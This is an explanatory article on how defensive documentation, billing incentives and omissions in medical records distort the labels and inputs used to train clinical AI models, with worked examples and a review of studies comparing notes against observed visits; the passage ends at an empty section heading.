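# Training medical AI on records distorted by defensive documentation

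## What medical records are written for and how AI learns from them

An electronic health record is the file a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient, with notes, test results, orders, diagnosis codes and billing data. Doctors and nurses use it to care for the patient. Researchers and software companies also use large collections of records to train artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, forecast diagnoses, summarise long charts or draft new notes.

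Clinicians write medical records for several readers, some of whom are not involved in treatment. A doctor may add a sentence because a lawyer could read it, leave a mistake out of the record, or word a diagnosis with the insurer in mind. Defensive documentation means writing, padding or omitting entries mainly to guard against lawsuits, complaints or discipline. An AI model trained on these records has no other information about the patients, so it can learn any distortions the records contain. Most research on the problem comes from the United States, where malpractice law and diagnosis-based payment influence what clinicians write, and its findings may not apply in countries with different rules.

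### The parts of the record and who reads them

The central part of a medical record is the free-text note, in which a clinician describes the patient's complaint, the findings, what they think is wrong and a plan. The record also has more structured entries. The problem list is a running list of the patient's conditions, and diagnosis codes are standard codes for conditions from the ICD-10 classification. The insurance claim sent to whoever pays the bill includes these codes. Incident reports, in which staff describe harm or near-harm, belong to a separate hospital system.

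| Document | Who writes it, and when | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text note | Doctors, nurses and other clinicians, at each visit, shift or procedure | Colleagues, patients, insurers, courts |
| Problem list | Clinicians, who add and remove conditions over years | Colleagues, patients |
| Orders and test results | Clinicians place the orders; laboratories and imaging departments return the results | Colleagues, patients, insurers |
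| Diagnosis codes | Clinicians at an office visit; professional coders after a hospital stay | Insurers, health agencies, researchers |
| Insurance claim | Billing staff, after the visit or stay | Insurers, auditors |
| Incident report | Whoever discovers the event, usually within days | Managers, hospital lawyers |

Of all the parts of a medical record, the note has to serve the most readers. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, 2026) lists four purposes for it: reminding the writer, communicating with colleagues, keeping a legal and administrative record, and educating the patient. Chen writes that the legal purpose arose with malpractice liability, and that the educational one grew as hospitals began to let patients read their notes. Chen also repeats a maxim that medical students learn early, that an activity nobody documents "essentially did not occur".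 This is a sensible warning to a doctor who may have to justify a bill or defend a decision, but an analyst who applies it to patient data will wrongly assume that patients with no recorded falls never fell.

Hospital coders work from the notes, and under US rules they can code a diagnosis only if a clinician has written it down. The wording of a note therefore determines which diagnoses appear on the insurance claim. Test results depend less on wording, but the record contains them only if someone ordered the test.

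Hospitals deliberately keep incident reports out of the medical record. Baptist Health's *2020 ARE eGuide for Clinical at Nonhospital Sites* (2020), a handbook from one US health system, requires the employee who discovers an incident to report it within three business days and forbids any written reference to the report in the patient's record. NCDHHS's *Module N Incident Report* (2024), a training handout from North Carolina's health department, describes the report as confidential and meant for staff, management and the legal team. Osmosis' *Incident reports*, a teaching page for nurses, says the reports are kept out of the record because lawyers can use them in court. The ban does not cover the event itself. A sample fall form for nursing homes from AHRQ, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes a box for staff to confirm that they have also documented the fall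 in the medical record.

### Three pressures on the writer

Discussions of defensive documentation usually focus on fear of liability. A malpractice suit can come years after the care, and lawyers for both sides then work from the chart. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a headache, spends half a minute on the warning signs of something worse, and inserts a stock paragraph listing a dozen signs that she "discussed at length". That paragraph is defensive documentation. If she also orders a brain scan that she thinks the patient does not need, she is practising defensive medicine, which means giving extra tests or treatment mainly for legal protection. The chart may record the unnecessary scan accurately, whereas defensive documentation can make the record inaccurate even when the care was good. Defensive entries can also be accurate. If she instead decides against the scan, a careful explanation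 of why would protect her and help the next doctor.

Reluctance to record errors usually leaves gaps in the record. Suppose a nurse gives a patient twice the intended dose of a blood pressure drug, the patient faints and recovers, and the note reads "dizzy on standing, fluids given". The note is accurate but omits the cause. The fainting is an adverse event, meaning harm caused by care, whether or not anyone made an error. Fear of a lawsuit may explain the omission, but so may embarrassment, loyalty to a colleague or worry about a manager. These motives affect even confidential incident reporting. According to LSU Law Center's *Incident Reports*, a legal text, risk managers have to persuade nurses that filing a report neither blames a fellow employee nor admits negligence.

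Payment rules tend to add entries to medical records. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, sorts most hospital stays into payment categories called diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) and pays more when the hospital codes certain complications. Suppose a patient arrives with pneumonia while heart failure is also filling his lungs with fluid, and the doctor writes only "heart failure". A coder asks which kind, the doctor amends the note to "acute systolic heart failure", and the payment may rise. The new wording is accurate and describes the patient's condition more fully. Upcoding means coding a more serious or better-paid condition or service than the facts support, for instance by putting the same words on the chart of a patient whose heart failure has been stable for years. Both practices raise coding intensity, which is the number and severity of diagnoses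 a provider codes for equally ill patients, and both produce entries that look identical in the stored data.

### One fall, four documents

Ruth, a hypothetical 78-year-old, is in a US hospital with pneumonia, and Medicare covers her stay. At four in the morning on her third day, she gets up to go to the bathroom, falls and cracks her pelvis. Her nurse had forgotten to switch on the bed alarm. The Joint Commission (2015), which accredits US hospitals, estimated that hundreds of thousands of patients fall in these hospitals each year and that 30 to 50 percent of the falls cause injury. It cited a study in which an injury added 6.3 days to the stay.

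The nurse's note is the first record of Ruth's fall. *Falls and Fall Prevention in Adults*, from the Patient Safety Movement Foundation, recommends that the nurse examine the patient before moving her, document injuries and vital signs, ask the patient or a witness what happened, call the doctor, and tell the family. Ruth's nurse does all this and writes, "Found on floor beside bed, alert, pain in right groin, doctor notified." She leaves out the alarm. She may add that she had reminded Ruth to use the call button, which could be true, half true or a habit of phrasing. Fear of liability and reluctance to record error both influence what she writes, and nobody could separate their effects from the text alone.

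She then files an incident report, where the alarm has a better chance of appearing because the readers are colleagues trying to prevent the next fall. But legal caution affects this report too. NSO's *Incident reports*, advice from an insurer that sells liability cover to nurses, explains how to complete a report in a way that protects the nurse and the employer from its use in a lawsuit. Anyone counting falls later may need both the medical record and the incident reports. *Standardizing Post-Fall Huddle Processes* describes a hospital that records falls in the electronic record's flowsheets and in an incident reporting system, with no standard practice across its wider medical system.

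After Ruth goes home, a coder reads the notes and assigns codes for the pneumonia, the fracture and the fall. Each diagnosis also needs an indicator of whether it was present on admission, which can affect payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has tracked hospital-acquired conditions since October 2008. CMS's *Publicly Reported DRA HAC Measures Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines them as conditions, such as a pressure sore, that a patient can develop during a stay and did not have on arrival. They include injuries from falls, and according to PSQH's *Evidence-Based Methods and Tools Help Reduce Risk of Falls in Hospitals* (2012), Medicare does not reimburse the additional costs of these injuries. Medicare refuses this payment only for selected conditions, and other complications that arise during a stay can still raise the hospital's payment.

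CMS also pays the higher DRG when the indicator is "W", meaning the clinician cannot determine whether the condition was present at admission. Suppose Ruth had also stumbled at home the week before, and the doctor's note left open when the bone cracked. The hospital would be paid more than if the note said the bone cracked in the hospital. This creates an incentive to write vague notes, but it isn't evidence that anyone does so for the money, and a doctor may be honestly unsure.

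The hospital then sends the codes and indicators to Medicare on the claim, where they can count against it a second time. According to the Virginia Department of Health (2026), hospitals that perform worst on hospital-acquired conditions may lose 1% of their Medicare fee-for-service payment under the payment rule for fiscal year 2027. CMS's *Affected Hospitals* lists children's, cancer, psychiatric and veterans' hospitals among those exempt from the payment provision, so the same fall in one of those hospitals would be recorded under different incentives.

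### How AI uses the record

The simplest kind of medical AI predicts one outcome. Developers gather the records of past patients, label each with the recorded outcome, and adjust the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For a model of fall risk, the label might be a fall code on the claim. If the coder omits the code for Ruth's fall, the training data will list her as a patient who did not fall.

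Two rates describe how labels differ from actual events. The recording rate, *s*, is the share of real events or conditions that appear in the record. If 100 patients fall and 60 of their records include the fall, *s* is 0.6. The false recording rate, *f*, is the share of patients without the event whose records contain it. If 1,000 patients did not fall and ten of them have a fall code left over from an earlier stay, *f* is 0.01.

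Language models can learn from the notes themselves. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a family of models called Lang1 at NYU Langone Health in New York. They first trained the models to predict the next word in 180 million clinical notes, mixed with a larger body of web text. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on labels for five outcomes: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, denial of the insurance claim, and a score for chronic illness. Before fine-tuning, the models did no better than chance. Afterwards, the one-billion-parameter version averaged 85.2% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking of patients scores 100%.

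Jiang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning targets as objective ground truth, which is fair for some of the five and doubtful for others. A patient whose discharge status is "Expired" has died, whatever pressures the writer was under. The chronic illness score comes from diagnosis codes, so a model trained to predict it learns partly how sick the patient is and partly how thoroughly the hospital codes. Labels can also come from the prose of the notes. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) fine-tunes a model on questions about a patient's future, using notes from MIMIC-III, a public Boston hospital dataset. The model receives what clinicians had documented up to a given moment and has to predict later outcomes.

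A different family of models treats the patient as a sequence of coded events. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 50 models of clinical or biomedical language and 34 that produced representations of patients, mostly from structured codes. Nearly all the language models had learned from two public collections, and many of the others from small datasets or a single health system. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a much larger dataset. The model, Comet, learned from 118 million patients and 115 billion events in the pooled records of health systems that use software from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic records. Epic now calls the model Curiosity. Twenty organisations were validating it in August 2026, and the company plans to build it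 into its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

Comet is trained to predict the next recorded event in a patient's timeline. An event can be the start or end of a visit, a diagnosis code, a laboratory result, a medication order, a billed procedure or the passage of time. The billed procedures include the level of service, which is the doctor's claim about how demanding the visit was. The timeline leaves out notes, vital signs and records of which drugs the patient actually received. To forecast an outcome, the model generates many possible futures for the patient, event by event, and counts how often the outcome occurs.

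Such a model would receive only a few codes and an imaging order from Ruth's night. The source data give only the date of each diagnosis, so Waxler and colleagues assign it a time, either the start of the visit or midnight of that date, whichever is later. This would put Ruth's fracture four hours before her fall.

Other event models differ in what exactly they predict:

- Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained on 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research cohort, predicts the next diagnosis that a person has never had on record before, and the time until it appears.
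- RAVEN, the subject of *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), predicts every coded event at the patient's next visit, from about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone. Its developers gave repeated events less weight in training, because such models tend to lean on conditions that recur from visit to visit.

Delphi-2M offers early evidence that event models learn patterns of record-keeping as well as the course of disease. Some conditions reached the Biobank only through hospital records, which were not available for every participant. Shmatko and colleagues found that the model predicted these conditions at rates ten times higher, on average, for people who already had another hospital record. Part of the difference may be real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker, but the researchers concluded that some of it was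 an artefact of how the Biobank assembled its data.

A general language model can summarise a chart or answer a doctor's question about it without having been trained on such records. Any distortion then enters through the chart, even if the model's training data were flawless. Fierce Healthcare reported that more than 300 healthcare organisations were using Epic's chart summaries by August 2026. Other AI tools, called scribes, help write the records by listening to a visit and drafting the clinical note for the clinician to check. Epic's scribe covers more than 70 specialties, and 11 health systems use it for bedside nursing. Its drafts become part of the records from which later models learn, and scribes may affect billing as well as wording.

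Developers score the output of most of these systems against a reference standard, which usually also comes from the record. Comet's largest version scored 0.93 out of 1 at predicting which patients would receive a diagnosis of chronic heart failure within a year of a change in their cholesterol treatment. The reference standard was whether the diagnosis codes appeared in the record, so patients with uncoded heart failure counted as not having it, and patients given the code too readily counted as having it.

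## How a distorted record changes what a model learns

A model trained on medical records to predict strokes learns which patients will have a stroke entered in their records. Some strokes are never recorded, and the training data count those patients as having had none. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argued that this sets health care apart from other uses of machine learning, because in health data "neither y nor x is measured perfectly". Here *y* is the outcome the model predicts, and *x* is the patient information it receives. A developer who doubts that a photograph shows a cat can look at it again, but nobody can go back and examine a patient who stayed at home with a weak arm three years ago.

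Mullainathan and Obermeyer use stroke as their example. Before a stroke reaches the data, the patient has to seek care, a doctor has to order the right test, and somebody has to enter the code. Each step depends on things other than the stroke itself, such as the distance to the hospital or whether the doctor thinks of stroke. An input can therefore predict a recorded stroke merely because it is correlated with one of these steps. For example, a screening colonoscopy and two visits for sinusitis don't cause strokes, but they suggest a person who sees doctors readily and whose stroke would probably be coded. The model will predict a higher risk for such people and a lower risk for people who avoid doctors.

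The two researchers warned that models can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment. In a later presentation, Obermeyer (2023) argued that medical AI widely uses labels that come from human decisions, and that a model trained on them learns to automate those decisions. A doctor's habit of rarely suspecting stroke in younger patients affects only her own patients, but if a model learns that habit, it can affect patients in every hospital that installs the model.

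### The recorded-risk formula

The recording rate *s* and the false recording rate *f* are enough to describe how far a model's target can drift from the truth. Let *p(x)* be the true risk for patients with features *x*, meaning the share of them who actually have the event. Let *q(x)* be the recorded risk, the share whose records contain it. Then

*q(x) = s(x)p(x) + f(x)(1 − p(x))*

The first term covers patients who had the event and have it in their records, and the second covers patients who did not have the event but have it in their records. Both rates are functions of *x* because they can differ from one kind of patient to another. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equation in terms of error rates, with 1 − *s* as the false negative rate and *f* as the false positive rate, and allows both to depend on whether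 the patient received treatment.

Training pushes a model towards *q*, because for a large group of patients with identical features, the prediction that best fits the labels is the share labelled positive.

If *s* and *f* are the same for everyone, the damage is limited. The formula then rearranges to *q = f + (s − f)p*, which is a straight line that rises with *p* as long as *s* is larger than *f*. A patient at higher true risk always has a higher recorded risk, so the model can still rank patients correctly. The predicted risks themselves are wrong. Take the rates from the earlier illustration of falls, with *s* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.01:

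| True risk | Recorded risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 30.5% |

The recorded risk is too high for the safest patients and too low for everyone else. A nurse who has time to check the ten patients at highest risk would still pick the same ten, because the distortion doesn't change how patients rank. But a hospital that puts a bed alarm on every patient with a predicted risk above 10% would miss many patients it meant to protect, because a patient with a true risk of 15% gets a prediction of just under 10%.

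The ranking also depends on *s* being greater than *f*. If the two rates were equal, the record would carry no information about the event, and if *f* were larger, the ranking would be reversed. Guerdan and colleagues assume that *s* is greater, which is safe for most diagnoses because a patient with a disease is more likely to have its code than a patient without it.

### When the recording rate varies

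The assumption of constant rates is much harder to defend. Suppose a hospital has two wards with 1,000 patients each, and care harms 10% of patients in ward A and 20% in ward B. Ward A's manager treats errors as something to discuss, and staff write most of them down. In ward B, a nurse was disciplined last year over a note, and staff have become careful about what they write. No one in either ward records harm that did not happen, so *f* is zero.

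| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Recording rate *s* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmed patients with the harm on record | 80 | 40 |
| Recorded risk, which the model learns | 8% | 4% |

The model learns that the more dangerous ward is the safer one, so a hospital that uses it to decide where to send a patient-safety team will choose ward A. The order reverses because the wards differ more in recording than in harm. Ward B has twice as much harm as ward A, but ward A records four times as large a share of its harm. If ward B recorded half of its harm, its recorded risk would be 10% and the model would rank the wards correctly, though it would still underestimate the risk in both.

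Variation in *f* can do the same. Suppose a clinic's insurer pays more for patients with more diagnoses, so its staff code heart failure in 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who do not. A second clinic earns nothing extra from the code, and its rates are 70% and 1%. If 10% of the patients in each clinic have heart failure, the recorded risk is 18% in the first clinic and about 8% in the second. Even if 15% of the second clinic's patients had the disease, their recorded risk would be only about 11%.

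Research on emergency care in Florida suggests that recording rates also vary between groups of patients. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found that doctors were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in another patient, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. The researchers could measure this because later evidence can reveal a missed stroke. A model that takes its labels from the first visit alone would underestimate how often Black patients have strokes. Labels that also draw on later records would recover some of the missing cases. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of testing for heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) found that doctors tested many low-risk patients and left many high-risk patients untested, so recorded heart attack diagnoses also depend partly on whom doctors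 chose to test.

Guerdan and colleagues measured error rates by re-analysing an audit of an algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra care and used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, the cost measure had a false positive rate of 0.37 and a false negative rate of 0.39. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 0.64 and 0.13. In the formula, *s* was therefore 0.61 outside the programme and 0.87 inside it. An enrolled patient who certainly did not have high medical need had a 64% chance of a positive label, while a patient outside the programme who certainly did had a 61% chance. If these rates held for everyone within each group, a model that received enrolment as an input would rank every enrolled patient above every other patient, whatever their health. Guerdan and colleagues think closer supervision of enrolled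 patients, which raises their costs, could explain the gap.

One response is to withhold the misleading input. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that when the label is only a proxy for the true outcome, adding information can make predictions of that outcome worse. Their rule is to leave out any input that, with the model's other inputs held fixed, raises the expected value of the proxy but lowers that of the true outcome, or the reverse. The ward is such an input, because ward B has more harm but less recorded harm. A model without the ward as an input would predict 6% for everybody, which is far below the true average of 15% but would not send the safety team to the wrong ward.

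Deleting the ward's name may not hide the ward, because other entries can reveal it. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) note that a powerful model with enough data can infer where a record came from and use this in its predictions. The clues include which doctor ordered a laboratory test, whether the test took place at a weekend and which machine took a chest X-ray. They add that this can happen even when the model's only input is the pixels of the X-ray.

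### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A model's error has two parts. One comes from chance differences between samples of patients and shrinks as the sample grows. The other is the gap between *q* and *p*, which stays the same however many patients the developer adds.

In the two-ward example, more data would make matters worse. With only 100 patients from each ward, ward B's recorded rate would exceed ward A's by chance in roughly one sample in ten, and the model would then rank the wards correctly. With 10,000 patients from each ward, this would practically never happen. The estimates would settle at 8% and 4%, and the difference would be highly significant on any statistical test. Comet, the event model trained on data from 118 million patients, can estimate recorded risks for rare combinations of conditions that a smaller dataset could not cover, but adding patients does not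 recover falls that were never recorded.

Adding data from more hospitals helps if those hospitals keep more accurate records, or if their recording habits differ enough to show which patterns are local. Lasko and colleagues describe a common experience in which a model does badly at a new hospital, improves once its training includes that hospital's records, and then does little better than guessing at a third. In such cases, the model mostly learns one more set of local habits from the extra records.

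Training on test results instead of doctors' diagnoses can narrow the gap. Obermeyer's presentation proposes using, for example, whether a catheter examination found a blocked coronary artery, which he calls a good but imperfect proxy for the truth. How the doctor worded the note does not affect how the artery looks on the scan, but the result exists only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. According to the presentation, 98 to 99% of patients are untested, and a model's predictions for them are much harder to check.

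### Distorted inputs

A model can be trained on accurate labels but distorted inputs. For example, death in hospital is a reliable label, but a model that predicts it may still use diagnosis codes that reflect payment rules.

Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have serious heart failure and 20 of them die. The hospital also codes serious heart failure for another 100 patients who have a mild, stable form of the disease, and 5 of them die. Because 25 of the 200 patients with the code die, a model trained on the code learns to predict a 12.5% risk of death for all of them. This is correct on average, but too low for the 100 who are seriously ill and too high for the rest. More training on the code alone could not separate the two groups. Laboratory results or drug orders might, which is one reason why a single distorted input affects models with many kinds of input less.

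The error becomes more serious when the model is used at another hospital. If that hospital gives the code only to seriously ill patients, the true risk for patients with the code is 20%, but the model will still predict 12.5%. The same thing happens if the first hospital changes its coding. Unlike a distorted label, which gives the model the wrong target, a distorted input leaves the target correct but gives the model less information about it. The model's predictions then hold only while coding habits stay the same.

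Gaps in the inputs are also informative. Doctors order a test when they suspect something, so whether a test appears in the record is evidence about the patient even before anyone reads the result. Lasko and colleagues list practice patterns, staff, equipment and financial incentives among the factors that determine which observations are recorded. A model can use these signals well in the hospital where it learned them, but they may mean something else in another hospital.

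The hardest case is when the same habit distorts both inputs and labels. A hospital that codes thoroughly records more diagnoses in a patient's history and more in the following year's outcomes, so a model learns that a long list of past codes predicts a long list of future codes. That pattern partly reflects illness and partly reflects how thoroughly the hospital codes. Learning the hospital's coding habits helps the model predict the recorded labels, which improves its measured accuracy.

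*Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* sets out a statistical framework that covers both kinds of error. In this framework, an algorithm discriminates between groups when errors in the outcome or the inputs combine with selective entry of people into the data. According to the paper, a popular remedy called equalised odds, which requires a model to make errors at the same rates in every group, can increase discrimination when the outcome contains errors. The example of the two wards suggests why. If the model correctly warns about a patient in ward B whose harm nobody wrote down, the warning counts as a false alarm in the data. A developer who tries to equalise false alarms between the wards will then push the model to give fewer such warnings.

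### What a language model learns from notes

When a language model such as Lang1 learns to predict the next word of clinical notes, the note is both the input and the target. The training data contain no information about the patient beyond what the clinician wrote, and a false sentence counts as much in training as a true one would in its place.

Suppose doctors at a hospital paste a paragraph of warning signs into 80 of every 100 headache notes, but go through the list with the patient in only 30 of those 100 visits. A model that imitates the notes will include the paragraph in about 80 of every 100 headache notes it writes. The hospital's lawyers may be content with this, because the notes look the way they want. But the next doctor may take the paragraph as evidence that the patient knows when to come back, and would be wrong for about 50 of every 100 patients.

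Omissions from the record also affect what a model learns. If notes about fainting patients rarely mention that a nurse gave a double dose, the model learns to treat a double dose as an unlikely continuation of the text. When asked why a patient fainted, it may list dehydration first and drug errors far down, partly because dehydration is common and partly because people are willing to write it down. Text from outside the hospital, such as the web text in Lang1's training, can offset some of this because textbooks and research papers discuss drug errors openly.

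Wording that serves payment enters the model in the same way. The phrase "acute systolic heart failure" may appear because the patient suddenly became worse or because a coder asked for a more specific term, and the model learns how often the phrase follows other text but not which reason applied. *When data drive health*, an article on the history of medical records, includes a Twitter exchange in which one doctor complained that notes now serve billing instead of conveying "our observations, assessments, and plan". Another called the electronic record "mostly fluff with no substance". These complaints don't measure how much of a typical note is padding, but if the doctors are even partly right, a model that imitates notes well will reproduce the padding.

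Defensive text can still be useful as an input. A doctor who writes three paragraphs about a headache may have been more worried than one who writes a single line, so a model that predicts which patients will return to the emergency department can use the length of the note even if half of its sentences are untrue. Those untrue sentences would do harm in a summary, where a reader would believe them.

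### Stummer's three forces and the feedback loop

The most explicit theory of how these distortions could build up over time comes from a German paper, *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026). Stummer describes documentation as the product of three competing forces: clinical necessity (what the doctor observes and judges), administrative requirements (what the billing system demands), and institutional incentives (whatever brings in the most reimbursement). Every entry reflects all three, and Stummer considers it impossible, in general, to separate their effects afterwards.

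Stummer's main example is a family doctor's patient whose blood pressure is borderline high but does not yet call for drugs. The doctor has to enter a code and chooses I10, essential hypertension, because it is the closest one available, it justifies the monitoring visit for billing, and a vaguer code or none would bring a query from the regional association of insurance doctors. The resulting database entry is identical to that of a patient with clear-cut hypertension. Nobody has lied, and the code is valid under the rules, so routine checks for data errors will not flag the entry. In the formula, this practice raises *f* for hypertension, especially for patients near the borderline, where a prediction would be most useful.

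A feedback loop begins when a model trained on distorted records goes into use. Its risk scores, alerts or suggested codes influence what doctors write, and those entries become training data for the next version. Once a doctor accepts a suggestion, the entry looks the same as one the doctor thought of unaided. Stummer imagines a diabetes model for which the share of new screening referrals that follow an alert rises from 4% to 12% over three quarters, and the records from those referrals enter the next round of training. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* raises a similar concern, that an error in the record could spread through a system that learns continuously from it.

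The loop could amplify a distortion. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with borderline blood pressure have the hypertension code, and software suggests it for the other 60 because they look much the same. If doctors accept half of the suggestions each year, 70 patients will have the code after one year and 85 after two, with no change in anyone's blood pressure. A model retrained each year would estimate the chance of hypertension in such patients at 40%, then 70%, then 85%. But if each suggestion prompted doctors to measure the pressure again and remove codes that did not fit, the loop would make the record more accurate.

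The loop can also run without suggested codes. If the hospital with two wards sends its safety team to ward A, the team will probably find and record more harm there. Ward B gets no visit, so its recording rate stays at 0.2, and the records used to train next year's model make ward A look even worse by comparison.

Stummer's paper is theoretical and reports no empirical validation. Its proposed remedies, which include a score for how far to trust each code, come from Stummer's own earlier theory rather than from failures observed in working AI systems. Stummer writes that the coding of borderline cases "may" substantially inflate the recorded prevalence of hypertension, but does not measure the effect. The examples come from German outpatient care, and Stummer acknowledges that hospitals and American insurers may exert different pressures. The theory shows that a model could amplify its own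 coding errors in a loop, and which measurements would reveal this. Evidence from real records is needed to determine whether any deployed model has done so.

### When the distortion does not matter

Some models can be useful even when the record is distorted. Stummer concedes that a model that predicts death from laboratory values may face very little coding distortion, because neither the outcome nor the inputs come from billing codes. A model that only has to rank patients within one ward can tolerate a low recording rate if the rate is about the same for all of them.

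Lasko and colleagues defend models that use patterns specific to how a hospital works. When reading a film, a radiologist considers who ordered it and why. If a model can infer the same things from its inputs, they see no reason it shouldn't use them. They also expect that removing all such patterns from clinical data could make a model's predictions much worse. This is a good argument for a model that stays in the hospital where it was trained, but a weaker one for a model sold to hundreds of hospitals.

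Some models should learn the billing process. One of the Lang1 tasks is to predict whether an insurer will deny a claim, and the wording that coders prefer is the information the model needs. Problems begin when somebody uses such a model to answer a different question. According to a presentation by Mullainathan (2021), the algorithm that chose patients for extra care accurately predicted how much care both Black and white patients would use. But Black patients used less care than white patients at every level of health, so the predictions were biased when used to measure health. Black patients made up 18% of those whom the algorithm enrolled automatically, and Mullainathan calculated that the share would have been 47% without the bias. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others. A developer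 who compares the predictions with the labels will find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the choice of label.

The philosopher Eran Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the term target specification bias for the mismatch between what a model predicts and what its users want to know. He says it arises because decision makers usually want to know what would happen under a different decision, while the data contain only what did happen. According to a summary of the paper from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, better data or a better model alone cannot remove this bias. Suppose a nurse sits all night beside a confused patient who would otherwise have fallen. The record correctly shows no fall, so nothing is wrong with *s* or *f*. A model trained on a thousand such nights will still rate confused patients as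 safe, and a manager who relies on it to decide whether the nurse can go to another ward will get the wrong answer.

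## Notes compared with recordings of the visit

To measure *s* and *f* in real records, researchers need an account of the visit that does not come from whoever wrote the note, such as one from an observer in the room, a recording or an actor posing as a patient. These studies are rare because observation is expensive and doctors tend to resist audits. Most check what the doctor did rather than which disease the patient had, so the event that *s* and *f* refer to is usually a question asked, an examination performed or a piece of advice given.

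### Nine emergency doctors under observation

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) followed nine emergency medicine residents, licensed doctors still in specialist training, through 180 visits at two US teaching hospitals, ten per doctor at each hospital. An observer, usually a trained undergraduate, accompanied the doctor, ticked off each step of the physical examination on a checklist and made an audio recording. The doctors believed the study was about how they took histories and examined patients. They learned its real purpose only at the end, and three of the original twelve then withdrew over privacy concerns. If those three kept the least accurate notes, the published results overstate how accurate the doctors' notes were.

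The study covered two parts of the note. The review of systems lists the symptoms the doctor asked about in up to 14 body systems, such as the heart, the skin and the nerves. The physical examination lists what the doctor found by looking, listening and pressing. Berdahl and colleagues resolved ambiguity in the doctors' favor. If a symptom could belong to more than one system, they assigned it to give the most systems in the recording and the fewest in the note. They checked examination entries only when the wording implied something an observer could see. For example, they checked "lungs clear to auscultation", which means the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored".

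The typical note listed 14 systems in the review of systems, while the typical recording supported five. Across all notes, the recordings supported 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. Much of the gap came from the statement that all other systems were negative, which appeared in 97 of 177 notes and which the researchers read as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored this statement, the recordings supported 54.2% of the remaining entries. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 verifiable systems, or 53.2%.

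These percentages are the share of entries that were true, not *s* or *f*, but the counts set a lower limit on *f* for the review of systems. The 177 notes had room for 2,478 entries, at 14 systems each. They contained 1,961, of which 1,206 had no support in the recording, and left the other 517 spaces blank. If the doctors asked about none of the blank systems, they skipped 1,723 and documented 1,206 of those anyway, so *f* was 0.70. If they asked about some of the blank ones, *f* was higher. An entry in this part of the note is therefore weak evidence that the doctor asked the question. *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* (2020), a later paper by the same team on its methods, argues that research on doctors' behaviour should not rely on documentation alone.

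### Unconfirmed examinations cluster away from the complaint

The table gives the number of documented examinations that observers could not confirm. Berdahl and colleagues also checked whether these examinations were related to the reason for the visit.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
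| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

When patients came in with abdominal pain, doctors had almost always done the abdominal examinations described in the notes, but usually had not done the ear, nose and throat examinations described there. Across the whole table, observers could not confirm 7 of 101 documented examinations of the region the patient complained about, compared with 75 of 155 elsewhere. Notes of heart and lung examinations were fairly reliable for every kind of patient, perhaps because many doctors routinely listen to the chest.

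A physician describes the same pattern in Medical Economics (2026). He sent his wife to a surgeon about a hernia near her navel and received a note that documented a complete physical examination, including her breasts. She told him the surgeon had only asked her to lift her shirt.

The error is systematic because *f* depends on the patient's complaint and on the part of the body, whereas random slips would affect relevant and irrelevant examinations at similar rates. More data would therefore not remove it. If the stock text describes normal ears, a model trained on these notes will learn that patients with abdominal pain nearly always have normal ears, even though few of them had their ears examined.

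The same table is reassuring about the parts of the note that matter most for the visit. A model that predicts appendicitis from the abdominal examination would be using mostly genuine findings. In an interview about the study, *How Often Does Doctor's Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, the research team said that harm to patients was possible but, for this reason, rare. The comparison by complaint was a new method that nobody had validated, and some of its cells hold only a handful of patients, but the contrast between 3 of 55 and 27 of 33 is too large to be due to chance.

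### What notes leave out

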